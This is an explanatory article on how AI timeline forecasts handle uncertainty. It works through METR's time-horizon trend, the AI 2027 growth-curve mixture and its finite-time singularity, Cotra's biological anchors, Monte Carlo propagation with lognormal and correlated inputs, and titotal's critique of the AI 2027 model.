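# Uncertainty in AI timeline forecasts: mixing growth curves and propagating parameter uncertainty

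## What does an AI timeline forecast have to be uncertain about?

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the programming at a company that builds AI. Some forecasters survey experts, others compare the computing power of machines with that of the brain, and many arrive at a year by reasoning alone. Since 2025, much quantitative work has instead extrapolated a measured trend in what AI systems can do.

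In the simplest model of that kind, the forecaster takes a quantity that has risen steadily, decides which value of it would amount to the milestone, and computes the date on which the trend reaches that value. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the much-discussed April 2025 scenario AI 2027, calls a straight line on a graph "a great place for a forecast to start" in *Beyond The Last Horizon*. The group was referring to a line from METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems.

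### The trend: METR's time horizon

METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long a skilled human needs to do them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. The researchers timed professionals with about five years of experience on average on most of the tasks, and estimated the times for the remaining 21. AI systems then attempted each task about eight times.

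An AI tends to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. For each system the researchers therefore fitted an S-shaped curve that gives its chance of success at a task of any length:

chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply the curve falls, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The chance of success is one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the system's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve equals 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

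A 50% time horizon measures task length by how long people take, though it is often misread as how long an AI can work unattended. An AI that completes a two-hour task usually needs far less than two hours. The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, who are closer to a freelance contractor than to an engineer who knows the project.

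OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and its o3, from April 2025, one of 110 minutes. Between those dates the horizon of the best systems doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. That figure is the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. (By 2026 the newest systems had nearly outgrown the tasks. METR treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities are getting harder to measure.)

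With a doubling time in hand, the date follows from one line:

crossing date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

Kwa and colleagues chose a threshold of one working month, or 167 hours. That is 91 times o3's horizon, so reaching it takes six and a half doublings. At 207 days each, the doublings take about 3.7 years, which puts the crossing near the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues' own central estimate was mid-2029, because they extended the fitted line and o3's horizon was above it. Even in this simple model, the choice of starting point changes the forecast by half a year.

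### The threshold: two coding milestones

Forecasters care about a month-long horizon mainly because they want to predict when an AI could take over the work of building better AI. Programming is the best-measured part of that work. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which appeared alongside AI 2027, used a milestone called the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading company does, much faster and more cheaply. More precisely, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, with each copy finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers.

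The AI Futures Model, which the same group released in December 2025, forecasts a less demanding milestone, the automated coder, which is an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland explains that a company that replaced its programmers with automated coders would get as much done as those programmers did without AI help. Superhuman coders would have to match a workforce in which every programmer had 30 copies, all working 30 times faster.

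Neither definition mentions a time horizon, so forecasters have to decide what horizon would meet it. In the same document, Jurkovic's middle estimate for the 80% horizon that a superhuman coder needs was a month and a half of work, while Lifland's was ten years. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes, Jurkovic's threshold is about ten doublings away and Lifland's about sixteen. Fitting the past trend more carefully would not close that gap, because they disagree about what a given time horizon implies about an AI's abilities.

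### What drives the trend

METR's graph plots its trend against calendar time, but AI improves because companies use more computation for training and find better methods. Lifland distrusts the calendar as a guide because these inputs may not keep growing at their present pace. Investment and staff numbers cannot multiply every year indefinitely, and slower growth in them would slow progress, while AI that helps with research could speed it up.

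Many models therefore use effective compute, which is the computation used to train a system, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a company doubles its training computation and finds algorithms that need half as much computation for the same result, its effective compute quadruples. Forecasters can then separately estimate how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon takes and how fast effective compute will grow.

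The answer to that second question depends partly on the research speed-up, the factor by which AI accelerates AI research. Thomas Kwa uses a deliberately cautious formula for it in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). If AI does a fraction *f* of the tasks in negligible time and humans still do the rest, research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating half the tasks gives a speed-up of 2, and automating 90% gives 10. Kwa guessed that *f* was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which gives a speed-up between 1.33 and 2. A speed-up of 2 may not double the pace of progress for long, because each gain in efficiency tends to require more research than the last.

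### Constant, quickening and slowing growth

A trend with a constant doubling time is exponential and appears as a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis. Growth is superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the last, and subexponential if each takes more. Small changes in doubling time from one doubling to the next add up. The table shows a time horizon growing by a factor of 1,024 over ten doublings, from 15 minutes to a little over six working weeks.

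| Each doubling takes | Growth | Tenth doubling, if the first takes 4 months | All ten, if the first takes 4 months | All ten, if the first takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same time as the last | exponential | 4 months | 40 months | 70 months |
| 10% less than the last | superexponential | 1.5 months | 26 months | 46 months |
| 10% more than the last | subexponential | 9.4 months | 64 months | 112 months |

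The three curves are hard to tell apart over the first few doublings. If the first doubling takes 4 months, three doublings take 12 months on the exponential curve, just under 11 on the superexponential curve and a little over 13 on the subexponential curve. Ten doublings take well over twice as long on the subexponential curve as on the superexponential one.

The same labels apply when a forecaster measures growth against effective compute instead of months, but the same future can have a different label on each scale. Suppose each doubling of the horizon requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, which makes growth exponential on that scale. The doublings will come at shorter and shorter intervals in calendar time if AI-assisted research makes effective compute grow faster and faster, and at longer intervals if money for chips runs short.

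### From one date to a range of dates

Nobody knows the doubling time or the right threshold exactly, so a single date conveys too much confidence. Forecasters instead give a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of the probability over all the values a quantity might take. Its median is the value with half the probability on either side. The true value has a 10% chance of falling below the 10th percentile and a 90% chance of falling below the 90th, and the range between them is the 80% interval. Lifland was very unsure what horizon a superhuman coder needs, so his distribution for it was wide, with a median of ten years, a 10th percentile of one month and a 90th percentile of 1,200 years.

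Forecasters usually combine several uncertain inputs into one distribution of dates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input, favouring values the forecaster thinks likely, and calculates the resulting date. One draw might have a 4-month doubling time and ten doublings to go, for a wait of 40 months. The next might have a 7-month doubling time and sixteen doublings to go, for a wait of 112 months. After 10,000 draws, the computer sorts the dates from earliest to latest. The 1,000th is roughly the 10th percentile, the middle one is the median, and the 9,000th is roughly the 90th percentile.

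Kwa's model, a compact example, has eight parameters. Kwa gives each uncertain parameter, such as the share of research that AI already does, a range and a most likely value within it. Each set of values drawn from these ranges produces a trajectory of automation over the coming years. Most trajectories reach 99% automation of AI research by the early to mid 2030s, with the median in 2032. The spread comes from Kwa's ranges, which he describes as "basically educated guesses".

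### Uncertain numbers and uncertain equations

A forecaster may be sure that the time horizon grows exponentially but not know whether it doubles every 4 months or every 7. This is parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the values to put into an equation rather than about the equation itself. METR's estimates of the doubling time vary with the period covered. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. In the table, a doubling time of 4 months gives 40 months, and one of 7 months gives 70.

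A forecaster could also know that the doubling time is 4 months today but not know whether it will stay there. This is structural uncertainty, or uncertainty about the equations themselves. Measuring today's doubling time more precisely would not remove it. In the table, forecasts with a first doubling of 4 months range from 26 to 64 months, depending on the equations used.

A forecast can thoroughly account for uncertainty in its numbers while keeping its equations fixed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged doing this in their 2025 paper. They perturbed their data 10,000 times for each of several sources of error, such as the limited number of tasks and the noise in human completion times, and each time recalculated when AI would reach a one-month horizon. The 80% interval was only about two years wide. It did not account for future changes in the trend or for whether success at test tasks carries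 over to real work, which they said were the sources of most of their uncertainty.

Yet the border between the two kinds is not sharp, because a change of shape can often be written as a change in one more number. Let *d* be the doubling factor, the size of each doubling step relative to the one before. If the first doubling takes a time *T*, then *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 − *dⁿ*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

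or simply *n* × *T* when *d* is exactly 1. A *d* of 0.9 gives the superexponential row of the table and 1.1 the subexponential row. The three kinds of growth have become regions on a single scale, and the boundary between them has little practical meaning close up. With *d* at 0.99 growth is superexponential by definition, but ten doublings that start at 4 months take 38 months instead of 40. Lifland makes the same point about 0.99 in the AXRP interview. The AI 2027 model gave separate probabilities to the three shapes, whereas its successor treats *d* as an input with a distribution of its own.

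Although *d* is only one parameter, Kwa complains that it can move the AI Futures Model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. And *d* describes only curves whose doublings change by a constant ratio. No value of *d* fits a trend that holds steady for three years and then stalls because of a chip shortage, so a forecaster who takes that possibility seriously needs a different equation.

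Past data also don't clearly separate uncertainty about the doubling time from uncertainty about the curve. The measured doubling time is about 7 months since 2019 and about 4 months since 2023, which could reflect noisy measurements of a constant pace or a real speedup. A forecaster who thinks the pace is constant will widen the range for the doubling time, while one who thinks it has sped up will reconsider the curve.

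Forecasters have two methods for including such uncertainty in a forecast. In a mixture, they calculate a distribution of dates for each of several growth curves and average these distributions, weighting each by the probability they give its curve. In parameter propagation, they run a model many times, drawing every input from a distribution on each run. The resulting distribution of dates reflects their uncertainty about the inputs.

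## How does a weighted mix of growth curves produce a forecast?

The averaging behind a mixture fits into one formula:

P(milestone by *t*) = *w*₁ × P(milestone by *t* | curve 1) + *w*₂ × P(milestone by *t* | curve 2) + …

The vertical bar means "if this curve is the right one", and the weights *w* add up to 1. Suppose a forecaster gives 45% to a superexponential curve, 45% to an exponential one and 10% to a subexponential one. If the chances of reaching the milestone by the end of 2028 on those curves are 80%, 20% and 2%, the overall chance is 0.45 × 80% + 0.45 × 20% + 0.1 × 2%, or about 45%. The formula assumes that exactly one of the listed curves is right, so any future the forecaster leaves off the list gets no probability.

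A simulation gets the same result by picking a curve at random at the start of each run, with each curve's probability proportional to its weight. Out of 10,000 runs, about 4,500 follow the superexponential curve, 4,500 the exponential and 1,000 the subexponential.

### Averaging probabilities instead of dates

A weighted mix of growth curves averages the curves' probabilities for each date, not the dates themselves. Lifland's central inputs to the AI 2027 model, before some later adjustments, put the superhuman coder 37 months away on the superexponential curve, 73 months away on the exponential curve and 168 months away on the subexponential curve. With weights of 45%, 45% and 10%, the mixture keeps all three dates and assigns them those probabilities, rather than replacing them with their weighted average of 66 months.

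Suppose each curve's date has a bell-shaped spread around it, with standard deviations of 6, 12 and 30 months. The mixture then has a tall peak near 37 months, a lower and broader one near 73, and a faint hump much later. Its median is 58 months. By then, almost all the superexponential runs have reached the milestone, contributing 45% of the probability, and the earliest ninth of the exponential runs contribute the other 5% needed to reach half. None of the curves has its central date near 58 months, and the monthly chance of reaching the milestone around then is less than a quarter of what it is around the first peak.

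A median that sits between two peaks is also sensitive to the weights. If the forecaster moves ten percentage points of weight from the exponential curve to the superexponential one without changing the curves, the median falls from 58 months to 45.

The forecast has two peaks only if the curves' dates are far apart compared with the spread around each. Two equally weighted bell curves of the same width merge into a single peak when their centres are within two standard deviations of each other. A forecast with one smooth peak can therefore combine curves whose dates are years apart.

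### The AI 2027 model, step by step

AI 2027 came with two models of when a superhuman coder would arrive. The simpler one, called time-horizon extension, continued METR's trend until it reached the required horizon. The other estimated when AI would match the best humans on a set of AI research tasks, then added time for the gaps between those tasks and real work. Lifland trusted the second model more, but both used the same weights for the growth curves, and the effect of those weights is easier to follow in the simpler model.

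Every run of the simpler model starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, then draws a length for the first doubling. Lifland and Jurkovic considered three estimates of the doubling time. METR estimated 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months for 2024 onwards, though the second estimate rested on few data points. The third estimate was 2.5 months for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software bugs. The longer trends were more robust but the recent ones were faster, so Lifland and Jurkovic chose a median of about 4.5 months, with a range around it for the runs to draw from.

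The computer then picks a curve. Lifland gave 45% to superexponential growth, 45% to exponential and 10% to subexponential. Jurkovic gave 40%, 50% and 10%. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who went through the model's code in 2025, puts superexponential and exponential growth at "roughly 40%" each, which is a little low for three of the four figures. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before on the superexponential curve (doubling factor *d* = 0.9) and 10% more on the subexponential curve (*d* = 1.1).

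The total time *S* for *n* doublings is the sum of their lengths, the first of which is *T*₀:

*S* = *T*₀ + *T*₀*d* + *T*₀*d*² + … + *T*₀*d*ⁿ⁻¹

Multiplying both sides by *d* gives the same list of terms moved along by one place:

*dS* = *T*₀*d* + *T*₀*d*² + … + *T*₀*d*ⁿ

Subtracting the second line from the first removes everything except the first term of one and the last term of the other. That leaves *S*(1 − *d*) = *T*₀(1 − *d*ⁿ), so

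*S* = *T*₀ × (1 − *d*ⁿ) ÷ (1 − *d*)

The model measures time horizons in working time, at 2,000 hours a year. Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half is therefore 250 hours, almost exactly 10 doublings from the start, and Lifland's ten years is 20,000 hours, or about 16.3 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the exponential curve reaches Jurkovic's threshold in 45 months and Lifland's in 73, while the superexponential curve reaches them in 29 and 37 months.

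Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. That difference adds 28 months to the forecast on the exponential curve but less than 8 on the superexponential curve, because the six extra doublings come when doublings have become short. The more weight a forecaster gives to the superexponential curve, the less the forecast depends on the time horizon a superhuman coder needs.

### A curve that reaches infinity

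The superexponential curve doesn't just get steeper. As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, and the total time for all the doublings approaches

*T*₀ ÷ (1 − *d*) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into those 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. It is easier to see if the equation gives the time horizon after *t* months, as titotal rearranged it:

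time horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − *t* ÷ 45)^−6.58

After 36 months the horizon is about five working years, compared with 64 hours on the exponential curve. After 44 months it is more than nine million working years, compared with 219 hours. At 45 months the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite. Beyond that the formula gives meaningless results. When titotal used it to calculate the time horizon in 2030, it returned a complex number.

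The date of the singularity depends only on the first doubling time and on *d*. As titotal points out, a forecaster could start the curve at a nanosecond and require a horizon of a trillion years, and the forecast date would hardly move. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve would pass a trillion years about two hours before the singularity at 45 months. Lifland's uncertainty about the threshold therefore barely changes the forecast on this curve. At his 90th percentile of 1,200 years, the superhuman coder arrives after 41 months instead of 37. On the exponential curve, the same change delays it from 73 months to 104.

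The weight on the superexponential curve is the mixture's minimum probability of reaching the milestone by that curve's singularity, however long a horizon the milestone requires. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, Lifland's 45% weight gives at least a 45% probability of reaching the milestone within 45 months of progress. The singularity comes after 25 months if the first doubling takes 2.5 months, the low end of the forecasters' range, and after 90 months if it takes 9 months, the high end.

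titotal reports that a Reddit user tested the simulation by changing its starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026. The change adds about 36 doublings. With Lifland's threshold and before any research speed-up, these take more than 13 years on the exponential curve but at most 8 months on the superexponential one. The superexponential runs therefore stayed where they were and kept the peak in place.

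Lifland replied, in notes added to the forecast in May 2025, that the weights depend on the starting horizon. He thinks the arguments for superexponential growth are stronger at long horizons, so anyone who starts the model from a much shorter horizon should also lower the chance of such growth. He changed the model that month so that this chance rises as the horizon lengthens. This is a fair reply to the nanosecond test, since nobody chose 45% with a nanosecond horizon in mind. But it doesn't address the other half of titotal's point, because raising the threshold doesn't change the starting horizon or its weight.

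titotal accepts that a curve with a singularity can still be a usable approximation over a short stretch, and the model does stop following it at the threshold. But the stretch isn't short for Lifland, whose median threshold is ten years of work. Whether an infinite time horizon is a reasonable thing to predict at all depends on the arguments for superexponential growth.

### The research speed-up acts on every curve

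The months so far are 2024-months. A 2024-month is the amount of progress AI made in a month at the 2024 pace. The model assumes that AI helps researchers more and more on the way to the superhuman coder, so each successive 2024-month of progress takes less calendar time.

The published code calculates the research speed-up as

*v* = *m*₀ × (*m*₁ ÷ *m*₀)^(*p* ÷ *P*)

where *p* is the progress made so far and *P* is the total the run needs. The speed-up today, *m*₀, is about 1.1. The speed-up when the superhuman coder arrives, *m*₁, has a median of 8.5 for Lifland and 5.5 for Jurkovic. This applies only to better algorithms, which the forecasters took to be half of AI progress in 2024. The other half comes from more computing power, which the model leaves at its normal pace. The overall pace is therefore the average of *v* and 1. With Lifland's central values, it rises from 1.05 times the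 2024 pace at the start to 4.75 times at the end.

The code mistakenly applied the formula to the whole speed-up. Lifland and Jurkovic had meant to apply it only to the part above 1, which would grow from 0.1 to 7.5, and then add the 1 back. As a result, the code gave a speed-up of 3.06 halfway to the milestone instead of 1.87. In December 2025 they reported that the error had made the model's median forecast about 9 months earlier.

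The speed-up applies to all three curves, including the one called exponential. On Lifland's exponential curve, every doubling takes 4.5 2024-months, but the first takes a little over 4 calendar months and the last takes about 1. On his subexponential curve, doublings lengthen from about 4 calendar months to about 6, then shorten to under 5 as the speed-up outweighs the growing difficulty.

This is why titotal puts "exponential" in quotation marks and says the curve is superexponential. The AI 2027 forecasters replied that they had meant growth relative to progress at the 2024 pace, but granted that the label could confuse people. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added the qualifier "before taking into account AI R&D automation" to the question about the three curves.

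The label is accurate with the qualifier, but Lifland's 45% for exponential growth is not a 45% chance that METR's straight line continues. None of the three curves keeps a constant doubling time in calendar months once AI starts to speed up research. A forecaster who expects the line to continue would have to add a fourth curve or set the speed-up to almost nothing.

The model ends with two smaller adjustments. It adds a median of 4 months for making the AI fast and cheap enough to count as a superhuman coder, and the speed-up shortens this period too. It then subtracts a median of 1.2 months because companies' internal systems are better than their released ones. With both forecasters' central values, the published equations give the following waits, in months.

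| Curve | Jurkovic's weight | Jurkovic, doublings alone | Jurkovic, adjusted | Lifland's weight | Lifland, doublings alone | Lifland, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 40% | 29 | 19 | 45% | 37 | 20 |
| Exponential | 50% | 45 | 28 | 45% | 73 | 39 |
| Subexponential | 10% | 71 | 44 | 10% | 168 | 89 |

The full simulation draws most of these inputs from distributions, so its dates spread widely around the ones in the table, but the table still explains much of the published results. Lifland's median was August 2027, 29 months after March 2025 and about halfway between his superexponential and exponential dates. His most likely year was 2026, when the superexponential curve reaches the milestone. The median and the most likely year differ partly because they reflect different curves.

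Jurkovic's median was also in 2027, despite his much lower threshold. On the superexponential curve, the two forecasters' adjusted dates were only about a month apart. Their forecasts differed mainly at the late end, where the 80% interval from this model ran to 2033 for Jurkovic and 2039 for Lifland.

### An older mixture: Biological Anchors

An earlier well-known forecast, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, worked the same way as AI 2027. It forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, and when somebody would be able to afford that much.

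Cotra used the human brain as her guide to the first question, since it shows that general intelligence is possible. But there are several ways to count the computation that went into "training" a brain, and they give very different answers, so she assigned weights to six hypotheses, or anchors. The table follows the summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, and lists computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

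| Anchor | What it takes as the guide | Median FLOP needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network (three versions) | A network with the brain's processing power and a typical size for that power | 10³², 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ | 65% in total |
| Genome | A network with the brain's processing power and as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
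| Evolution | All the computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | All the anchors are much too low | not given | 10% |

The three neural network anchors differ in how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the system has made it better or worse. Cotra called this the effective horizon length, which is unrelated to METR's time horizon. She let it range from one second's to a billion seconds' worth of human experience, and considered it the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

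She chose the weights by judgement. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5%, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another reason was that the anchor implied a substantial chance that about as much computation as went into AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, would already be enough to produce transformative AI. The evolution estimate assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm and that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time.

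The anchors also show why a mixture has to average probabilities rather than FLOP requirements. The median requirement is ten trillion times larger for the evolution anchor than for the lifetime anchor. A weighted average of the FLOP figures would be about 10⁴⁰, almost all of it from the evolution anchor, which has only 10% of the weight. The hypotheses that Cotra found most plausible would then have almost no effect on the forecast.

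Cotra projected how much computation a developer could afford in each year. She assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training runs would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. To get the chance of transformative AI by a given year, she multiplied each anchor's weight by the chance that its requirement would be affordable by that year, then added the results.

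The mix gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The probability was still well below 100% in 2100 partly because 10% of the weight was outside the anchors.

Cotra's report mixes several hypotheses about how much compute is needed and uses one set of trends for reaching that amount. In the AI 2027 model, Lifland and Jurkovic each gave a single distribution for the required time horizon and mixed three growth curves for reaching it. The formula works for either kind of mixture, but the weights express uncertainty only about the question that the forecaster has split into cases.

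Cotra's date did not hold up well. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that events mostly confirmed the assumptions her critics had challenged, but that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. By 2022 Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040. Weighting six anchors could protect against choosing the wrong one, but all six relied on largely the same projections of prices, spending and algorithms. If those projections were too slow, every anchor's date would be too late, and changing the weights would not correct the cause.

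## How is uncertainty carried through each parameter?

The weights in the AI 2027 model cover only whether successive doublings get shorter, get longer or stay the same. Most of its other uncertain inputs, such as the current doubling time and the horizon a superhuman coder needs, have their own distributions. Parameter propagation turns those distributions into a distribution of dates.

The forecaster gives an 80% interval for each uncertain input in the model and fits a distribution to that interval. The forecaster then runs the model thousands of times with values drawn from these distributions and calculates percentiles from the resulting dates.

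The number of runs affects only the precision of the calculation. Lifland used 5,000 runs to test each change to his model, and warned that the resulting medians were not precise to within a month or two. More runs would reduce that noise but wouldn't correct an interval that is too narrow or in the wrong place.

### Where the intervals come from

Some intervals start from measurements. The AI 2027 forecasters chose 2.5 to 9 months for the doubling time after looking at three measured trends, which ranged from 2.5 to 7 months. Other intervals are mostly guesswork, particularly in benchmarks-and-gaps, the more complex of the two AI 2027 models. It needs an estimate for each gap between real work and RE-Bench, its set of AI research tasks.

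Lifland and Jurkovic published the reasoning behind each estimate. For the gap between projects with automatic tests and projects where the AI gets only a vague description of what to build, Lifland guessed that doing without the feedback in RE-Bench would take 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real work gives even less feedback, and then by 10% to 50%, because earlier progress would already have covered much of the distance. OpenAI's o3-mini gave a result of roughly 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed about right to him, so he used it. If the three ranges are independent 80% intervals of the kind the forecasting model uses, their product is closer to 0.7 to 27 months.

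Lifland estimated a median of 3 months for the gap between small and large codebases, with a range of 0.5 to 18 months, a factor of six on each side. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch put the median at 11 months. For the feedback gap, their median was 18.3 months, compared with 6 months for Lifland and 3 for Jurkovic.

Each simulation uses one forecaster's intervals, so its results don't reflect these disagreements. The benchmarks-and-gaps model gave a median of 2027 with Jurkovic's inputs, 2028 with Lifland's and 2032 with FutureSearch's.

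### Fitting a lognormal distribution

Forecasters often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. It suits a doubling time because it allows only positive values and treats errors as multiplicative, so the true value is as likely to be less than half the median as more than twice it.

For an 80% interval from *a* to *b*, the fit takes three steps:

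median = √(*a* × *b*)

σ = ln(*b* ÷ *a*) ÷ 2.563

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and 2.563 is the number of standard deviations between the 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve. For the interval of 2.5 to 9 months, the median is √22.5, or about 4.7 months, slightly above the 4.5 the forecasters had in mind. The upper end is 3.6 times the lower, so σ is 0.5, and the mean is 4.7 × 1.13, or about 5.4 months. The mean is higher than the median because a few very long doubling times raise it. The most likely value, 3.7 months, is lower than both.

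To sample a doubling time, the computer draws a number *z* from a standard bell curve and multiplies the median by e^(σ*z*). A *z* of −1 gives 2.9 months, and a *z* of +1 gives 7.8 months.

Some inputs have a minimum other than zero. The research speed-up from a superhuman coder, for example, should not be below 1, because a speed-up of 1 means no help. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore subtracted 1 from both ends of the interval, fitted the lognormal and added the 1 back. Lifland's interval of 2.5 to 40 becomes 1.5 to 39, which gives a median of 7.6 before adding 1 and 8.6 after, compared with his stated median of 8.5.

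### The Full Takeoff Model and GATE

The researcher Tom Davidson had already applied the procedure to a large model of AI progress, his Full Takeoff Model. Like Cotra's biological anchors report, it estimates how much computation it would take to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any cognitive task. It also divides work into many tasks that AI gradually takes over. As AI automates more software and chip research, that research speeds up, so AI can do the remaining tasks sooner.

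Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the organisation's website for the model, which summarises 10,000 draws of the model's parameters. The draws on the results page, *Monte Carlo analysis*, are based on Davidson's beliefs about the parameters, with a median training requirement of about 10³⁶ FLOP using 2022 algorithms. The median date for AGI is 2043, with a 10th percentile of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2100 or later. A second set of draws uses a more aggressive distribution for the computation required.

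Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson assumed, and updating the model with newer data moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those dates are near the 10th to 20th percentiles of the original distribution, so they were within its range but unlikely.

GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, also starts from a training requirement and lets automation speed up research. With every parameter set to its median, it puts AGI in 2034. That date comes from a single run and may differ from the median date across many runs.

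### Why a run of medians is not the median run

The median of the sum of two lognormal inputs is greater than the sum of their medians, so setting each input to its median only approximates the model's median date. titotal largely used this method to examine the AI 2027 model, and later added a note that lognormal inputs make it an approximation.

If an AI has to cross two gaps, each with an interval of 0.5 to 18 months and therefore a median of 3, the medians add up to 6 months. But if one gap takes 0.5 months (its 10th percentile) and the other takes 18 (its 90th), the total is 18.5. At the 25th and 75th percentiles, the total is about 9. Good luck on one gap can save at most 3 months, while bad luck on the other can add far more. The bad luck outweighs the good in half the runs, and all of those take longer than 6 months. Some of the remaining runs do too, so the median total is above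 6 months. If the two draws are independent, it is about 8.5.

The benchmarks-and-gaps model adds up several such gaps. Excluding the time-horizon step, the medians of Lifland's six gaps sum to 24.5 months and the means to about 68. The median total is between those figures, so a run with every gap at its median underestimates the median total.

Differences between medians are also misleading. In the Full Takeoff Model's results, the median date for AI to be able to automate 20% of the economy's tasks is 2038.3, and the median date for 100% is 2043.3. These dates are five years apart, but the median length of the transition across runs is only 2.9 years. Means can be subtracted safely. The mean dates are also five years apart, and the mean length of the transition is 5.1 years. The small discrepancy is probably because the model stops at 2100.

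The shortcut doesn't always give too early a date. AI 2027's simpler model, time-horizon extension, multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings on its exponential curve. The number of doublings is as likely to be 30% below its median as 30% above, and a 30% cut changes a product by a larger factor than a 30% rise. The median of the product is therefore slightly lower than the product of the medians. The forecasters compared the two and found little difference in the date.

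### Inputs that rise and fall together

Drawing every input independently assumes that knowing the value of one gives no information about the others. That is implausible for the gaps between RE-Bench and real work. If AI quickly learns to handle huge codebases, the same skills will probably help it with vague instructions.

Lifland and Jurkovic therefore gave the gaps a correlation of 0.7. On each run, the computer draws one number from a bell curve for each gap, and these numbers tend to be high or low together. It converts each number into a percentile and looks up the gap length at that percentile in the distribution the forecaster chose. Each gap keeps its distribution, but short gaps tend to occur in the same runs.

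Jurkovic gave both the codebase gap and the feedback gap an interval of 0.5 to 18 months. The table shows the combined time for the two gaps under three assumptions about their correlation.

| Correlation | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.2 months | 8.5 months | 35 months |
| 0.7 (the model's value) | 1.3 months | 6.8 months | 36 months |
| 1 (always the same percentile) | 1 month | 6 months | 36 months |

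Correlation barely changes the late end of this range, because one very long gap is enough to make the total long. An early finish requires both gaps to be short, so correlation makes early finishes much more likely. It also brings the median total closer to the sum of the two gaps' medians, because fewer runs combine a short gap with a long one.

The choice of 0.7 is another judgement, and it has no distribution in the model. Leaving out correlations is also a choice, since it sets them all to zero.

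### Inputs without a distribution

The April 2025 model used fixed values for the starting time horizon, set at 15 minutes, and for the superexponential curve's speedup, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. titotal objected to both choices. METR's graph shows error bars around the time horizon, and titotal found no explanation for the 10% figure, although it is one of the most influential numbers in the model. He also argued that forecasters should estimate the long-term trend instead of relying on current values, which may reflect a temporary burst of progress.

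Lifland replied that giving the starting horizon a distribution would be plausible but would have little effect, and that it wasn't obviously better in principle. The arithmetic supports him on the size of the effect. The starting horizon affects the forecast through the number of doublings needed to reach the threshold, and the threshold is far more uncertain than the start. An 80% interval of 7.5 to 30 minutes for the starting horizon, for example, would increase the spread in the number of doublings by about 1% with Lifland's threshold and 3% with Jurkovic's. This doesn't answer titotal's point about temporary bursts, because a burst would also affect the doubling time.

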